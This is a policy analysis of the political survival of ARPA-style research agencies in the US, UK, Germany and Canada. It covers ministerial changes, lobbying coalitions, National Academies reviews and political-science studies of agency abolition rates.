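Andy Burnham, also of the Labour Party, became prime minister on July 20, 2026. Times Higher Education's *Lucy Powell named education secretary as science department axed* (2026) reported the same day that he was closing ARIA's sponsor, DSIT, and putting Jonathan Reynolds in charge of both business and science. The new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade took over ARIA. Digital policy went to the culture department, according to Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026).

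No minister can dissolve ARIA until 2032, but a prime minister can close the department that funds it in a day. The Act gives its powers to "the Secretary of State" without naming a department, so they passed to Reynolds without any amendment when the department closed. Vallance, the minister who knew ARIA best, left the government at the same time.

The merger could hurt ARIA if the new department is disorganized in its first months or years, or if it puts short-term needs ahead of long-term research. Huxiu's *上任第二天，英国新首相裁掉了科技部* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that an earlier merged business department took two years to work normally, and that universities fear a business department will favor short-term needs. Paul Nurse, in the Royal Society's *Changes to government science department*, wanted an assurance that science would not be a "junior partner." Supporters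 of the merger, including the former science minister Greg Clark, expect research to benefit from closer contact with the rest of the economy. ARIA could benefit too, provided that the new department is willing to wait longer for results than most business departments are.

Within weeks, Clifford accepted a senior job at Anthropic, an American AI company, and intended to remain ARIA's chair. Onwurah wrote to the government on September 4 that this created a clear conflict of interest, since much of ARIA's research involves AI (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Clifford resigned two days later.

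The science minister, Chris McDonald, defended the government's handling of Clifford's job. McDonald (2026) told Onwurah that officials had learned of it on July 31 and agreed on safeguards in August, including a rule that Clifford would take no part in decisions that could benefit Anthropic. He let Clifford stay until November 6 to allow an orderly handover, and ARIA could not partner with the company during that time. The safeguards might have prevented an improper decision, but they could not have made the arrangement look independent, as it needed to because ARIA asks the public to trust it without freedom-of-information requests.

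Clifford's departure gives ministers their first chance since the merger to choose ARIA's chair. A government can influence the agency mainly through this post, because the chair appoints the chief executive and the other executive board members. Ministers can also fill a second board seat, which has been empty since the businessman Strive Masiyiwa resigned in May 2026. These appointments will probably be better evidence of the Burnham government's intentions than any general statement of support for science.

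Fisher faced the Lords committee on September 8, two days after Clifford resigned. Drayson returned to his old concern and suggested that ARIA's American investment partners could become "acquisition partners" that help foreign investors buy its best inventions. Fisher replied that the partners had to set up British operations and invest all the money in Britain. Times Higher Education reported that she also admitted ARIA's funding was too concentrated around London, Oxford and Cambridge. In 2024–25, London, the South East and the East of England received 66% of this funding by value. That could become a political weakness under Burnham, because *Machinery of Government changes* (Cabinet Office, 2026) puts growth across the whole country at the center of the government's plans.

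None of these critics called for ARIA to close. Onwurah had praised its staff and the range of its programs a year earlier, and Drayson had told Clifford in 2024 that his committee wanted it to succeed. The Conservatives created the agency and Labour has increased its budget, so both have a record to defend, unlike Reform UK, which has never been in national government. Fisher herself told the Lords that ARIA "still has to prove its existence," whereas DARPA can point to the internet.

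A general election is due by August 2029, the funding settlement ends in March 2030 and the bar on dissolution ends in February 2032. ARIA is recruiting its next group of program directors to start in May 2027. The previous group joined in April 2025 and expected its programs to begin spending in 2026. If the new directors move at the same pace, their programs will begin spending in 2028, and any that last five years will run until 2033.

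## Who defends these agencies, and why similar ones closed or never started

ARIA lost two of its best advocates in 2026, when Patrick Vallance and Matt Clifford left their posts. Universities, companies, patients' groups and local politicians are longer-lasting supporters. ARPA-E and ARPA-H have both won such supporters, though ARPA-H's have had more success lately. Several similar agencies stalled before they had funded enough people to build this kind of support.

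### Who has a reason to lobby

An agency's first defenders are the people it pays. ARPA-E has funded more than 1,700 projects, an average of about four per House district, and AAU (2026) says in a one-page handout that the money has gone to nearly every state. A legislator with no interest in energy research may therefore have a local university or startup that needs ARPA-E. But the sums are small. If ARPA-E spread its FY2026 budget evenly, each district would get about $800,000 a year, and few members will fight their own party's leaders over that amount. ARPA-H's budget comes to about $3.4 million per district.

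Former staff can also help defend an agency, and short terms produce a lot of them. If ARPA-H renews none of its 27 program managers' three-year terms, about 90 people will have left the job within a decade. Many will go to universities, companies and investment firms, where they can explain the agency to people who have never dealt with one like it. Some will run other agencies. The current heads of ARPA-H and ARIA both used to work at DARPA.

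A department that needs the agency's results is probably a more valuable defender than either group. The Department of Defense can buy what DARPA develops, so it has its own reason to ask Congress for DARPA's budget. The Department of Energy buys few batteries or power plants, so ARPA-E's teams have to find private customers. Those customers may value the work, but they don't write the department's budget request.

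ARPA-H's supporters are well organized. On March 13, 2026, about 120 organizations asked the leaders of the two subcommittees that fund the agency for at least $1.7 billion for FY2027, an increase of $200 million. The signers included Harvard, Stanford, the Foundation Fighting Blindness, the equipment maker Philips and Flagship Pioneering, a venture capital firm. They also asked Congress to keep the money available through FY2029, which would make it harder for a president to let it expire unspent. Finally, they asked Congress not to take the money from the NIH. That request was probably necessary to get so many signatures, because medical schools depend far more on the NIH than on ARPA-H.

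A similar coalition had asked for at least $1.5 billion for ARPA-H for FY2026 in a December 2025 letter (O'Toole, *AAMC Joins Community Letter Urging $1.5B for ARPA-H in FY26*). Congress provided $1.5 billion less than two months later. The letter may not have affected that decision, because the Senate had already proposed the same amount.

Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin, the senior Democrat on the Senate subcommittee, quickly opposed the FY2027 request to cut ARPA-H's budget to $945 million. *Baldwin: Trump’s Proposed ARPA-H Budget Cut Is ‘Dead On Arrival’* (Robles, 2026) called her reaction a positive sign for a recently formed advocacy group that wants a larger budget for the agency. That group may be ARPA-H GO, which had signed the March letter. House Republicans then rejected the cut as well but did not give the coalition the extra $200 million it wanted, which suggests that legislators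 are easier to persuade to repeat last year's figure than to raise it.

### What a regional hub protects

Congress did not want ARPA-H to settle in Washington, and members spent years competing for the agency's offices. In September 2023 the agency chose Dallas for a hub that would work on clinical trials and patients' needs, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, for one that would connect researchers with investors. A third, near Washington, would deal with the federal government. Texas Republicans supported the Dallas hub even though Biden had founded the agency. Roll Call's *ARPA-H announces first two regional hubs* (2023) reported that Michael Burgess had led 18 Texas lawmakers in a letter supporting Dallas the week before the announcement. Senator Ted Cruz had signed a bipartisan letter from the Texas delegation in October 2022, and his office later presented the decision as a win he had championed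 "from the very beginning."

ARPA-H also named ten "spokes," existing research centers in states from Alaska to Florida that would work with the hubs. They were useful politically as well as scientifically, but their effect on the budget is hard to see. One was in Alabama, the home state of Robert Aderholt, who chaired the House subcommittee that funds ARPA-H. Shortly before the announcement, his subcommittee had proposed cutting the agency's budget to $500 million, and it proposed the same amount the following year.

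In January 2026, the administration ordered ARPA-H's Cambridge hub to stop everything except a women's health initiative. An ARPA-H official told VentureWell, the nonprofit that ran the hub, that the government intended to end its agreement "in large part or in full." Both Massachusetts senators and five of the state's representatives signed a letter of protest, arguing that stopping the hub after two years of full operation would waste the money already spent on it. According to GBH, 59 people at the hub stood to be directly affected. Governor Maura Healey also demanded that the president lift the stop-work order. Her office's *Governor Healey Demands President Trump Reopen ARPA-H Hub in Massachusetts* (2026) put the state's total gain from ARPA-H at about $330 million.

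Local industry had its own investment to protect. *Boston Globe: Mass. Lawmakers Seek Answers*, a notice from the state's biotechnology association, MassBio, describes a 16-month campaign by the governor, the congressional delegation, a hospital group and others to bring the hub to Cambridge. The campaigners already knew each other and had agreed on the argument, so they could respond within days.

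ARPA-H denied that it was closing the hub and said it was only evaluating vendors. On February 20 it announced it was ending its contracts with the managers of both the Massachusetts and Texas hubs. Skinner, who covers innovation policy for the nonprofit SSTI, reported that the agency promised to keep offices in Dallas and Boston and to deal with the spokes more directly. By March 16 ARPA-H had reaffirmed that it would stay in Massachusetts. The lawmakers welcomed this commitment in *Moulton, Trahan, and Other Massachusetts Delegation Members Issue Statement on ARPA-H Commitment* (2026), published by Seth Moulton's office.

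The protest may have saved the office, although ARPA-H's denial suggests the agency may have meant to keep it all along. The contract was still lost. The lawmakers were in a weak position because Massachusetts elects only Democrats to Congress and Republicans controlled both chambers. They were also defending a location, and an agency can keep its Cambridge office while changing all the work done there. A hub therefore protects against closure much better than against redirection.

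### The National Academies' two reviews of ARPA-E

ARPA-E's supporters can also point to two independent reviews that Congress requested. The first, the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), covered the agency's first six years. The committee examined how ARPA-E chose and managed projects, studied completed awards, and compared the agency's publications and patents with those of other Department of Energy offices. It did not assess whether ARPA-E's benefits exceeded its costs, or whether the government could have spent the money better elsewhere, because the data did not exist.

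The committee found that about half of the projects had produced peer-reviewed papers, 13% had obtained patents and a quarter had attracted further funding. It approved of program managers' wide discretion. Projects chosen this way seemed likely to do at least as well as those chosen with less discretion. But most awards lasted about three years, and a new energy technology usually takes decades to reach a large market. The committee therefore concluded that ARPA-E is "not failing and is not in need of reform," which is a good result for a young agency but far from proof that it has succeeded.

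Some coverage of the review dropped that caution amid the politics of 2017. The National Academies published the review on June 13, three weeks after the president had asked Congress to close ARPA-E. *National Academies tout research program Trump wants to kill* (Marshall, 2017) presented it as a rebuttal of the administration, but *National Academies Report Affirms ARPA-E's Early Progress* (Ambrose, 2017) noted that it was too early to tell whether the agency would achieve its long-term goal. A few weeks later, an opinion article in The Hill, which the National Academies list among their press coverage, told Congress that the review had found ARPA-E "overwhelmingly successful."

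The review gave ARPA-E's supporters a respectable source to quote, but it did not create their support. The six Republican senators had already written to the president in May, and two weeks after the review came out, House appropriators still proposed no money for the agency.

The Energy Act of 2020 required the second review, which the National Academies released on August 20, 2026. The committee was free to recommend closing ARPA-E, but it called the agency indispensable and asked Congress to fund it reliably. *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns* (Hiar, 2026) lists more than $4.2 billion in awards to over 1,700 projects since 2009, at least 173 new companies, and $15.2 billion that those companies later raised from private equity investors. Grist adds that about 40% of grants had a "crowding in" effect, meaning other companies took up a technology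 after an ARPA-E team showed it could work.

The committee also found that companies with ARPA-E awards later obtained more patents and investment than applicants the agency had turned down (Lowry, 2026, *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation*). It recommended raising the annual budget of SCALEUP, which helps earlier award winners prepare for the market, from about $40 million to $120 million. It advised the agency to move on from solar panels and electric cars to harder problems such as fusion, seasonal energy storage, and steel and cement made without carbon emissions.

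ARPA-E paid for this review, and the National Academies disclosed conflicts of interest for two committee members. One advised a firm that invests in clean energy technologies, some of which ARPA-E has funded. The other, who had once worked at ARPA-E, managed a laboratory division whose staff held ARPA-E awards. Opponents could object to these ties, and they are a reason to read the praise with some care. But they are hard to avoid, because someone who has never started an energy company or run a research portfolio would struggle to judge either.

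The review's influence on FY2027 is unclear. House appropriators had voted to cut ARPA-E to $300 million three months before the review appeared. The National Academies were also in dispute with the president, who had threatened in July to bar them from federal contracts. Officials can also support a cut without disputing the evidence that ARPA-E works. When Grist asked the Department of Energy about the agency, the department praised it for advancing the president's energy agenda but defended the proposed cut as "fiscal discipline."

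### Why $15.2 billion of later investment does not prove success

The most quoted figure is the $15.2 billion, about $3.60 for every dollar of awards. AAU used the same counts of awards, companies and investment in its handout five months before the review came out, so they probably come from ARPA-E's own records. The counts may well be accurate, but they don't show what would have happened without ARPA-E.

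ARPA-E tries to choose good teams, and good teams also attract investors, so its winners could find investors more often than rejected teams even if the awards made no difference. Suppose 200 teams apply for 40 awards. Sixty of the teams are strong, and each has a 30% chance of finding an investor with or without an award. The other 140 each have a 10% chance. If the agency picks 30 strong teams and 10 weak ones, about 25% of its winners will find investors, compared with about 14% of the rejected teams. The agency could then truthfully announce that its winners did nearly twice as well.

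The 2026 committee's comparison with rejected applicants has this weakness, unless it also adjusted for how promising each team looked at the start. It is still much better than a plain total, because both groups at least wanted to do this kind of research. A stronger test would compare teams that only just won with teams that only just lost, since those should be almost equally good. Researchers can easily find such teams at an agency that funds everyone above a certain score. This is harder at ARPA-E, which has no strict cutoff because its managers use their own judgment, though that discretion may make the agency better.

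Investment is also a poor measure of whether a technology works or helps anyone. ARPA-E funded Natron Energy, which was developing sodium-ion batteries. Natron announced a $1.4 billion factory in North Carolina in 2024, but the company shut down in 2025 after failing to find investors. Fervo, which turns underground heat into electricity, had ARPA-E's support as early as 2019 and became a public company in 2026. The amount Fervo has raised doesn't show whether that support was essential or only mildly helpful.

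The early figures, by contrast, would have been misleadingly low. In 2016 ARPA-E counted $1.25 billion of private investment and 36 new companies. A legislator who judged it on those numbers would have missed most of the later growth, although part of that growth came from newer awards. Arati Prabhakar, then DARPA's director, had told the 2017 committee that an agency seeking transformational inventions has "no viable metrics for judging success." The committee used metrics anyway because, the National Academies explained, federal energy research receives more scrutiny than defense research.

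Even a favorable review and a long list of companies may not be enough to save an agency. In 2001 the National Research Council, the National Academies' research arm, judged the government's Advanced Technology Program effective, but Congress abolished it six years later.

### Agencies that lasted, closed or never started

The Advanced Technology Program (ATP) helped companies pay for risky research. It relied more on competitions than on program managers, so it was similar to an ARPA-style agency but not strictly one. It belongs in the comparison because its critics used the same arguments that the Trump administration later used against ARPA-E.

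| Agency | Start | Money | What settled its fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA (US) | Created February 1958 | About $520 million at first; over $4 billion a year by the mid-2020s | The Pentagon gave it new work after it lost its space programs in 1958–59 |
| SPRIND (Germany) | Founded December 2019 | About €1 billion planned over ten years; roughly €220 million in 2024 | Parliament gave it more freedom in late 2023 |
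| ATP (US) | Authorized 1988 | About $340 million at its peak in FY1995 | Congress replaced it in August 2007 and gave its successor no money for FY2012 |
| HSARPA (US) | Authorized November 2002 | $500 million authorized for FY2003; tens of millions a year for risky work after 2006 | Its department moved most research money elsewhere in 2006 |
| ARPA-I (US) | Authorized November 2021 | $3.2 million in FY2023 | Congress created it but did not fund it at a useful scale |
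| Education agency, ARPA-ED (US) | Proposed February 2011 | $90 million requested | Congress declined to create it |
| Climate agency, ARPA-C (US) | Proposed 2021 | $200 million requested for FY2022 | Congress provided nothing, and the administration folded the idea into ARPA-E's next request |
| Canadian agency, CARPA | Promised September 2021 | C$2 billion promised | The April 2022 budget replaced it with a different kind of agency |

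DARPA nearly became a short-lived agency itself. It began in charge of the American space program, but NASA opened in October 1958 and took over the civilian part, and the Pentagon soon gave most of the military part to the armed services. The Pentagon kept DARPA open with work on missile defense and on detecting nuclear tests, and the agency began funding computer research a few years later. In 1969 Congress demanded that defense research have a direct military purpose, and DARPA dropped or moved some projects in response, including some on AI. It has survived every change of president since Eisenhower, although it was created by a directive from the secretary of defense rather than a detailed law like ARPA-E's.

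Germany's SPRIND, the Federal Agency for Breakthrough Innovation, is a company owned by the federal government. Angela Merkel's coalition founded it, and Olaf Scholz's coalition gave it more freedom over salaries, investments and unspent money, after its leaders had complained for years about government rules. Friedrich Merz's coalition took over in May 2025 and kept it. This is some evidence that SPRIND can survive changes of government, but the Social Democrats belonged to all three coalitions, so it has not yet operated under a government made up entirely of parties that had no part in creating or reforming it.

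ATP had opponents almost from the time it grew large. President Reagan signed the law that created it, and Bill Clinton expanded it. Republicans who won Congress in 1994 called it corporate welfare and tried to end it. For ten years the House often proposed to give it nothing and the Senate restored the money, much as happened to ARPA-E in FY2018. Its main defender, Democratic Senator Ernest Hollings of South Carolina, retired in January 2005, and Congress cut the program by about two-fifths the next year. In August 2007 the America COMPETES Act, which also created ARPA-E, replaced ATP with a smaller Technology Innovation Program, which received no money for FY2012 and closed.

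The Homeland Security Advanced Research Projects Agency (HSARPA) had many possible customers within its own department, including the border patrol, the Coast Guard and airport security, and they wanted better equipment soon. In 2006 the department's new head of research moved most of the money to divisions that would build what those customers asked for, and left HSARPA a small fund for riskier ideas. Later reorganizations attached HSARPA's name to ordinary research divisions and then dropped it. The department made these changes without asking Congress to abolish the agency.

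The other four agencies never funded research on the scale their supporters intended. ARPA-I, for infrastructure, came from a transportation law that both parties supported, but its first appropriation covered little more than planning. Presidents proposed the education and climate agencies, but Congress did not accept them. In Canada, the Liberal government dropped its campaign promise of an ARPA-style agency within eight months, without being prompted by an election or by opponents. It planned instead an agency to help companies do more research, on Finnish and Israeli models, and later postponed that one.

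### Testing four explanations

An ARPA-style agency can survive without a committed user for its results. ARPA-E has lasted since 2009, despite repeated requests to close it, without a department that buys its inventions, and SPRIND has no such user either. People who study these agencies often suggest that one may be necessary, because DARPA has one and has lasted longest. But a user can even do harm, as HSARPA shows, because customers with urgent problems will usually prefer a slightly better scanner next year to a remarkable one in fifteen years. The Pentagon has helped DARPA by being large enough to buy ordinary equipment elsewhere and leave DARPA to take risks. Canada seems to have learned from DARPA's example, since Mark Carney's government returned to the idea in 2025 with a defense research bureau called BOREALIS.

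Bipartisan founding explains less about which agencies survive than people often assume. It helped ARPA-E, because Republicans could defend an agency created by a law that George W. Bush had signed. But 19 Republican senators voted for the law that created ARPA-I, and Congress still gave the agency almost no money. That was a large infrastructure law, and legislators who voted for it may barely have noticed the small research agency it included. ATP also had founders in both parties, but it became a partisan target after Clinton adopted it. ARPA-H, founded by a Democratic president, has kept its full budget under a Republican one.

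Small size seems to protect an agency from people looking for large savings but make it more vulnerable to other opponents. ARPA-E's budget is less than 1% of its department's, so closing it would do little to reduce a deficit. The Technology Innovation Program was tiny when Congress ended it. Even at its height it received only about $70 million a year, a fifth of ATP's peak, and shrinking had removed most of the companies that might have defended it. DARPA has survived despite being by far the largest agency in the table.

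The last explanation, an adaptable purpose, fits the survivors best. DARPA moved from space to missile defense within about a year. ARPA-E has also shifted its focus as presidents changed. The Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025) commits the agency to restoring "U.S. energy dominance through firm, baseload power," meaning power available at all hours. This goal is very different from Obama's climate plan, but it suits geothermal and fusion companies well. The American Nuclear Society's *ARPA-E commits $135 million for fusion commercialization* reported the agency's largest recent commitment to fusion, made while the administration was asking Congress to cut the agency's budget by 43%.

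The Technology Innovation Program counts against this explanation too. When Congress replaced ATP with the new program, it tried to answer ATP's critics by barring large companies from receiving money and telling the program to concentrate on critical national needs. The program still closed within five years. HSARPA also adapted, but it did so by becoming an ordinary research office, which left it with nothing distinctive to defend. An agency can change its subject and survive, but if it gives up risky projects or its managers' independence, it may no longer have a reason to exist.

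So none of the four is necessary or sufficient. The cases suggest a fifth explanation, a large early appropriation. ARPA-E received $400 million in the 2009 stimulus law, and ARPA-H received $1 billion in its first year. ATP was paying hundreds of companies by the time Republicans tried to end it, and it survived another twelve years. ARPA-I and the proposed agencies had no award winners to write letters for them. Part of this pattern must be reverse causation, since Congress gives money to agencies that already have strong support. Even so, a government that wants a new agency to last would do better to give it substantial funding in the first year than to spend that year improving its statute.

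### What it costs to win support

Supporters of an agency need results they can point to. In their March 2026 letter, ARPA-H's supporters highlighted the agency's first commercially viable medical device, a low-cost injector that would let patients treat chronic diseases at home. The injector could help many people, but it was far less likely to fail than a project to transplant an eye, and supporters cited it because it was ready before the agency was four years old. A director who watches which projects supporters advertise will be tempted to fund more low-risk projects that produce results quickly.

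Managers can be strongly tempted to choose safe projects even when risky ones are much better value. Suppose a manager has $60 million for ten projects. Ten safe projects, each with a 60% chance of producing $15 million in public benefit, would produce $90 million on average. Ten risky projects, each with a 5% chance of producing $400 million, would produce $200 million on average. But the risky group has a 60% chance of producing no successes, while the safe group will almost certainly produce several. A manager who expects a hostile budget hearing in three years therefore has a good personal reason to choose the safe group, even though that choice cuts the expected public benefit by more than half.

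The 2017 committee warned that pressing ARPA-E for short-term successes would put its long-term mission at significant risk, and it recommended following teams for at least ten years after their funding ended. That is sensible, but an agency whose budget is decided every year can't wait ten years for evidence. The 2026 committee recommended performance measures that reward risk-taking. It also found that ARPA-E had shifted its hiring toward older candidates and people from the national laboratories, and away from those who had only worked in industry. The shift doesn't prove that the agency has become cautious, but very few of its program managers now have worked at a startup, where people get used to failure.

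The committee's advice on SCALEUP could add to the pressure. Helping proven teams reach the market produces companies and investment, the results that persuade legislators. The committee wanted Congress to add the extra $80 million for SCALEUP to ARPA-E's total budget. If Congress instead told the agency to take it from the $300 million that House appropriators have approved, SCALEUP would use 40% of the budget, leaving less for new ideas.

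Local support also makes it harder for an agency to stay independent of the groups seeking its money, because it relies on them to defend it. The 2017 committee found that ARPA-E had so far kept that independence. But a program manager who stops a failing team may be taking jobs from the district of someone who votes on the agency's budget, and a governor who spent 16 months winning a hub is unlikely to accept that its work has gone badly. DARPA can stop projects more freely because the Pentagon will ask for its budget anyway, while ARPA-E and ARPA-H depend on the supporters whose projects they have to stop.

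## How often government agencies are abolished, and what raises the risk

There are too few ARPA-style agencies to establish how often they close or why, but political scientists have tracked hundreds of other government bodies in the United States and Britain and found that closure is common. In the main American study, more than half of the agencies created after 1945 had closed by the end of 1997. American agencies are more likely to close when their opponents win power, but the British evidence on this is mixed.

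### How a small yearly risk adds up

The *hazard rate*, h, is the chance that an existing agency is abolished in the next year. If h stays constant, an agency's chance of surviving t years is (1 − h)^t. The hazard rates below are illustrations, not estimates for any real agency.

| Yearly hazard | Chance of surviving 4 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 92% | 82% | 67% |
| 5% | 81% | 60% | 36% |
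| 10% | 66% | 35% | 12% |

A 5% yearly risk may not worry a director much, but 40% of the agencies that face it will close within ten years.

An agency's risk of abolition changes with politics, so multiplying its chances of surviving each year gives a better estimate. Suppose an agency faces a 3% risk of abolition in each of eight ordinary years and a 9% risk in each of two years when its opponents control the government. Its chance of surviving the decade is 0.97^8 × 0.91^2, or about 65%. If all ten years were ordinary, it would be about 74%.

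### Why Kaufman and Lewis disagree

Herbert Kaufman concluded in a 1976 book that government organizations are at least very durable. Of the agencies inside US executive departments in 1923, only 27, about 15%, had disappeared by 1973. If the risk of disappearing was constant over those 50 years, it was about 0.3% a year, which would give an agency a 97% chance of lasting a decade.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, found a hazard more than ten times as high. He used the government's official handbook to list 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, of which 251 (59%) had closed by the end of that period. The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* also gives 59%, but the study's abstract gives 62%. The data cover 6,550 agency-years, one for each year an agency existed, so on average about 3.8% of existing agencies closed each year. An agency with that hazard every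 year would have a 68% chance of lasting ten years.

Part of the disagreement arises because Kaufman's two lists omit agencies that both opened and closed between them, such as one that opened in 1930 and closed in 1945. Suppose a government founds ten agencies a year for the 50 years after the first list, and each has a 5% chance of closing each year. By the time of the second list, about 315 of the 500 would have closed, and a researcher comparing the lists would see only the 185 or so that survived.

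This gap doesn't explain why the 1923 agencies lasted so well. Many had probably already survived their most dangerous years, since the list also left out agencies that closed before 1923. Kaufman also looked only at executive departments, whose agencies may be safer than independent ones. Lewis adds that agencies founded before 1933 more often had a statutory basis.

Lewis followed agencies from their creation, so his abolition rate is the better guide for a young agency such as ARPA-H. Kaufman's rate may be more accurate for an agency that has lasted for decades, such as DARPA.

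### American agencies and their opponents

Lewis also tested which circumstances were associated with closure. He used a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how much each circumstance multiplies an agency's risk of closure at a given time when the others stay the same.

| Circumstance | Hazard compared with other agencies or years |
|---|---|
| The president belongs to a different party from the president at the agency's creation | About 67% higher |
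| One party holds the presidency and Congress | About twice as high |
| The president is a Republican | About 46% higher |
| The country is at war | About 2.6 times as high |
| A statute created the agency | About half as high as for agencies created by executive action |

A new House majority had no clear effect by itself. The risk was greatest when one party had created an agency while controlling both the presidency and Congress, and the other party then won control of both. Lewis reports that this combination raised the hazard by 236%, but he seems to have added effects that this kind of model multiplies. Multiplying his estimates gives a hazard nearly five times that of an agency that faces none of these conditions.

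One election can affect similar agencies differently. Before they won Congress in 1994, Republicans promised to close three science agencies in the Department of the Interior. They eliminated the Bureau of Mines and most of its work. The National Biological Service lost its independence, but most of its staff and functions moved to the third agency, the US Geological Survey, which survived.

A statute protects an agency because a president can undo an executive order but needs Congress to repeal a law. For most of the period Lewis studied, however, presidents could also abolish agencies through reorganization plans, a power that lapsed in the 1980s. A statute may therefore give better legal protection today than his estimate suggests.

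### When an agency is most at risk

People who study bureaucracy have disagreed about how an agency's risk of abolition changes with age. The traditional view is that an agency is most vulnerable when it is new and becomes safer as it gains allies. A rival theory is that it is safest when new, because its founders are still in power, and becomes more vulnerable as they leave.

In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis (2004) proposed that the risk of abolition rises and then falls as an agency ages. In their mathematical model, politicians don't know at first whether a new agency is any good, and they learn mainly from occasional bad news such as a scandal or a visible failure. Closing an agency is expensive and hard to reverse, so politicians do better to wait for more evidence. The risk starts near zero because a new agency has had little time to fail. It rises as the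 worst agencies build up a record of failure, and falls once most of them have been closed.

One study covered 398 agencies from Lewis's data, excluding those that Congress or the president had meant to be temporary. By the end of 1997, 227 had closed. The agencies' risk of closure rose and then fell as they aged, but the timing of the peak is uncertain. It came at about five years in the raw data and between five and twelve years in models that accounted for politics and the economy. Results from a third method were consistent with a peak in either the second or the fifth year.

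The theory is worrying for ARPA-style agencies because their failures come before their successes. Politicians who learn mainly from bad news could turn against a good agency while it is still young.

Carpenter and Lewis also found, contrary to the usual expectation, that agencies were less likely to close when the government ran large deficits. Closing an agency costs money at first, because departing staff must be paid and any continuing work moved, so a government short of cash may put it off. But the result is fragile, because when they allowed for the number of new agencies created each year, the effect shrank and was not statistically significant at the 5% level in any of their three main models.

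The researchers counted only legal closures, arguing that governments rarely eliminate an agency by cutting its budget and that such cuts often come before a formal closure anyway. That is reasonable for a study of abolition, but it makes the result less reassuring for a research funder, because a deficit could make a government less willing to abolish an agency and more willing to cut its budget.

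In *After Enactment*, Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) followed federal programs after Congress had created them and found that Congress commonly restructured or ended them and made large changes to their funding. They argue that a Congress is most likely to change, cut or end a program when its party makeup differs greatly from that of the Congress that passed it. Their work is more relevant to researchers than the agency studies, since an agency can survive while Congress cuts the program that funds their research. But federal programs are usually much larger and more permanent than the five-year research programs that ARPA-H managers design, which Congress does not vote on individually.

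### Parties and ministers in Britain

Greasley and Hanretty (2016), in *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, did not find that a change of party is more dangerous for an agency in Britain than in the United States. They had expected a greater risk in Britain, where a government with a majority in the House of Commons can pass almost any law it wants. They compared yearly official lists of public bodies from 1985 to 2008, checked disappearances against parliamentary records and news reports, and counted 420 closures among 723 bodies.

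To measure political change, they used budget speeches to place each government on a left–right scale, then calculated its distance from the government that had created each body. A typical increase in that distance changed a body's risk of closure at any given time by about 0.1%. The plausible range was from 11% lower to 12% higher, so an effect as large as the one Lewis found in the United States is unlikely in these data. Right-wing governments did close more bodies on average, whoever had created them.

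Greasley and Hanretty offer three possible reasons. British governments may not design agencies to serve their own party's aims, so a successor has less to undo. The parties may spare each other's agencies because each expects to lose power again. Or agencies may adapt enough to a new government that it would gain little by closing them. The last explanation fits ARPA-E, which has found work that suits both Barack Obama's climate policy and Donald Trump's energy policy.

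Britain changed its governing party only once during the study period, when Labour won in 1997. The study's left–right scale also picks up smaller shifts, such as the one from Margaret Thatcher to John Major, but one change of party is weak evidence for a general rule. Greasley and Hanretty also warn that the long single-party governments of the period may not return.

Legal form made a clearer difference. Bodies with executive powers and the most independent kind of government department had a risk of closing in a given year about 46% lower than purely advisory committees. This is good news for ARIA, which has its own legal identity, staff and budget. Purpose mattered too, with regulators about half as likely to close in a given year as bodies that represented consumers or other groups. Bodies meant to keep ministers' interests out of decisions, such as the Arts Council for England when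 it awards grants, had a risk about 27% lower than the representative bodies, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no difference.

*The Politics of Agency Death*, by James, Petrovsky and colleagues, examined executive agencies, which carry out government services within a minister's department, from 1989 to 2012. It found that ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those that attracted a lot of media attention. Agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to close than others, and replacements performed no better than the agencies they replaced.

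The two British studies can both be right. Greasley and Hanretty left out executive agencies because they have less independence from ministers. A minister may enjoy reorganizing units inside the department but hesitate to interfere with an independent body, because doing so can involve a new law and a public argument. A new minister can also come from the same party as the last one, as Jonathan Reynolds did when he took over responsibility for ARIA in July 2026. A measure of distance between governments would largely miss that change.

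ARIA is protected by statute from dissolution until 2032, so it is safer than an executive agency from a minister who wants to make a mark. But James and colleagues found that agencies had some protection from closure if they depended less on money voted by Parliament, and ARIA, ARPA-E and ARPA-H all get nearly all of their money from the government. James and colleagues' result on performance is also a reason to doubt that good evaluations will save an agency.

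### Closure, merger and redirection

The average risk of closure in Greasley and Hanretty's British data is about 7.4% a year, nearly twice the American figure. If that risk stayed constant, 47% of bodies would last ten years. The difference does not show that British agencies are twice as likely to lose their work, because almost half of the British agency-years belong to advisory bodies, which Lewis excluded and which close more often. Greasley and Hanretty also count mergers, splits and replacements as closures, because a body with a new name and structure has to earn its reputation again.

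The Apple and Pear Research Council shows how an agency's work can continue after the agency is abolished. It was set up in 1989 to do research for fruit growers, who paid for it through a levy. After a critical review, ministers dissolved it in 2003 and gave its work to the Horticultural Development Council. In the data, one council closed and the other survived, but a scientist working on apple disease might have noticed little change.

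Lewis used a somewhat narrower definition. He counted an agency as closed if its name, location and functions had all changed, even if many of its staff remained, but not if it had only changed its name or moved intact into another agency. Libgober (2023) quotes three scholars who compare the debate to an autopsy at which the doctors disagree about the cause of death and one insists the patient is still alive.

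An agency can also lose important work without closing under any definition, and a study of closures would record only that it survived. Britain's Food Standards Agency opened in 2000 to restore trust after a series of food scares. The coalition government elected in 2010 considered abolishing it, but instead took away its responsibility for food labeling and for checking that food is what the label claims. When companies later sold horse meat as beef, the government's auditors linked the scandal to those changes.

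### Can these findings predict the fate of ARPA-style agencies?

The American results do not apply easily to ARPA-style agencies. Lewis excluded research institutions, including the National Institute of Mental Health, which is part of the NIH, and by the same rule he would probably have excluded ARPA-H. The data in the closure studies end by 2012, so they do not cover the second Trump administration, which has relied more on firing leaders, withholding money and canceling awards than on asking Congress to abolish research agencies.

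An ARPA-style agency can be hard to classify. George W. Bush signed the law that created ARPA-E, so a researcher using Lewis's method would count Trump, a fellow Republican, as a friendly president in 2017, the year he asked Congress to close the agency. If the researcher instead dated ARPA-E from its opening in 2009, under Obama and a Democratic Congress, the agency would have faced the most hostile combination in the model in 2017.

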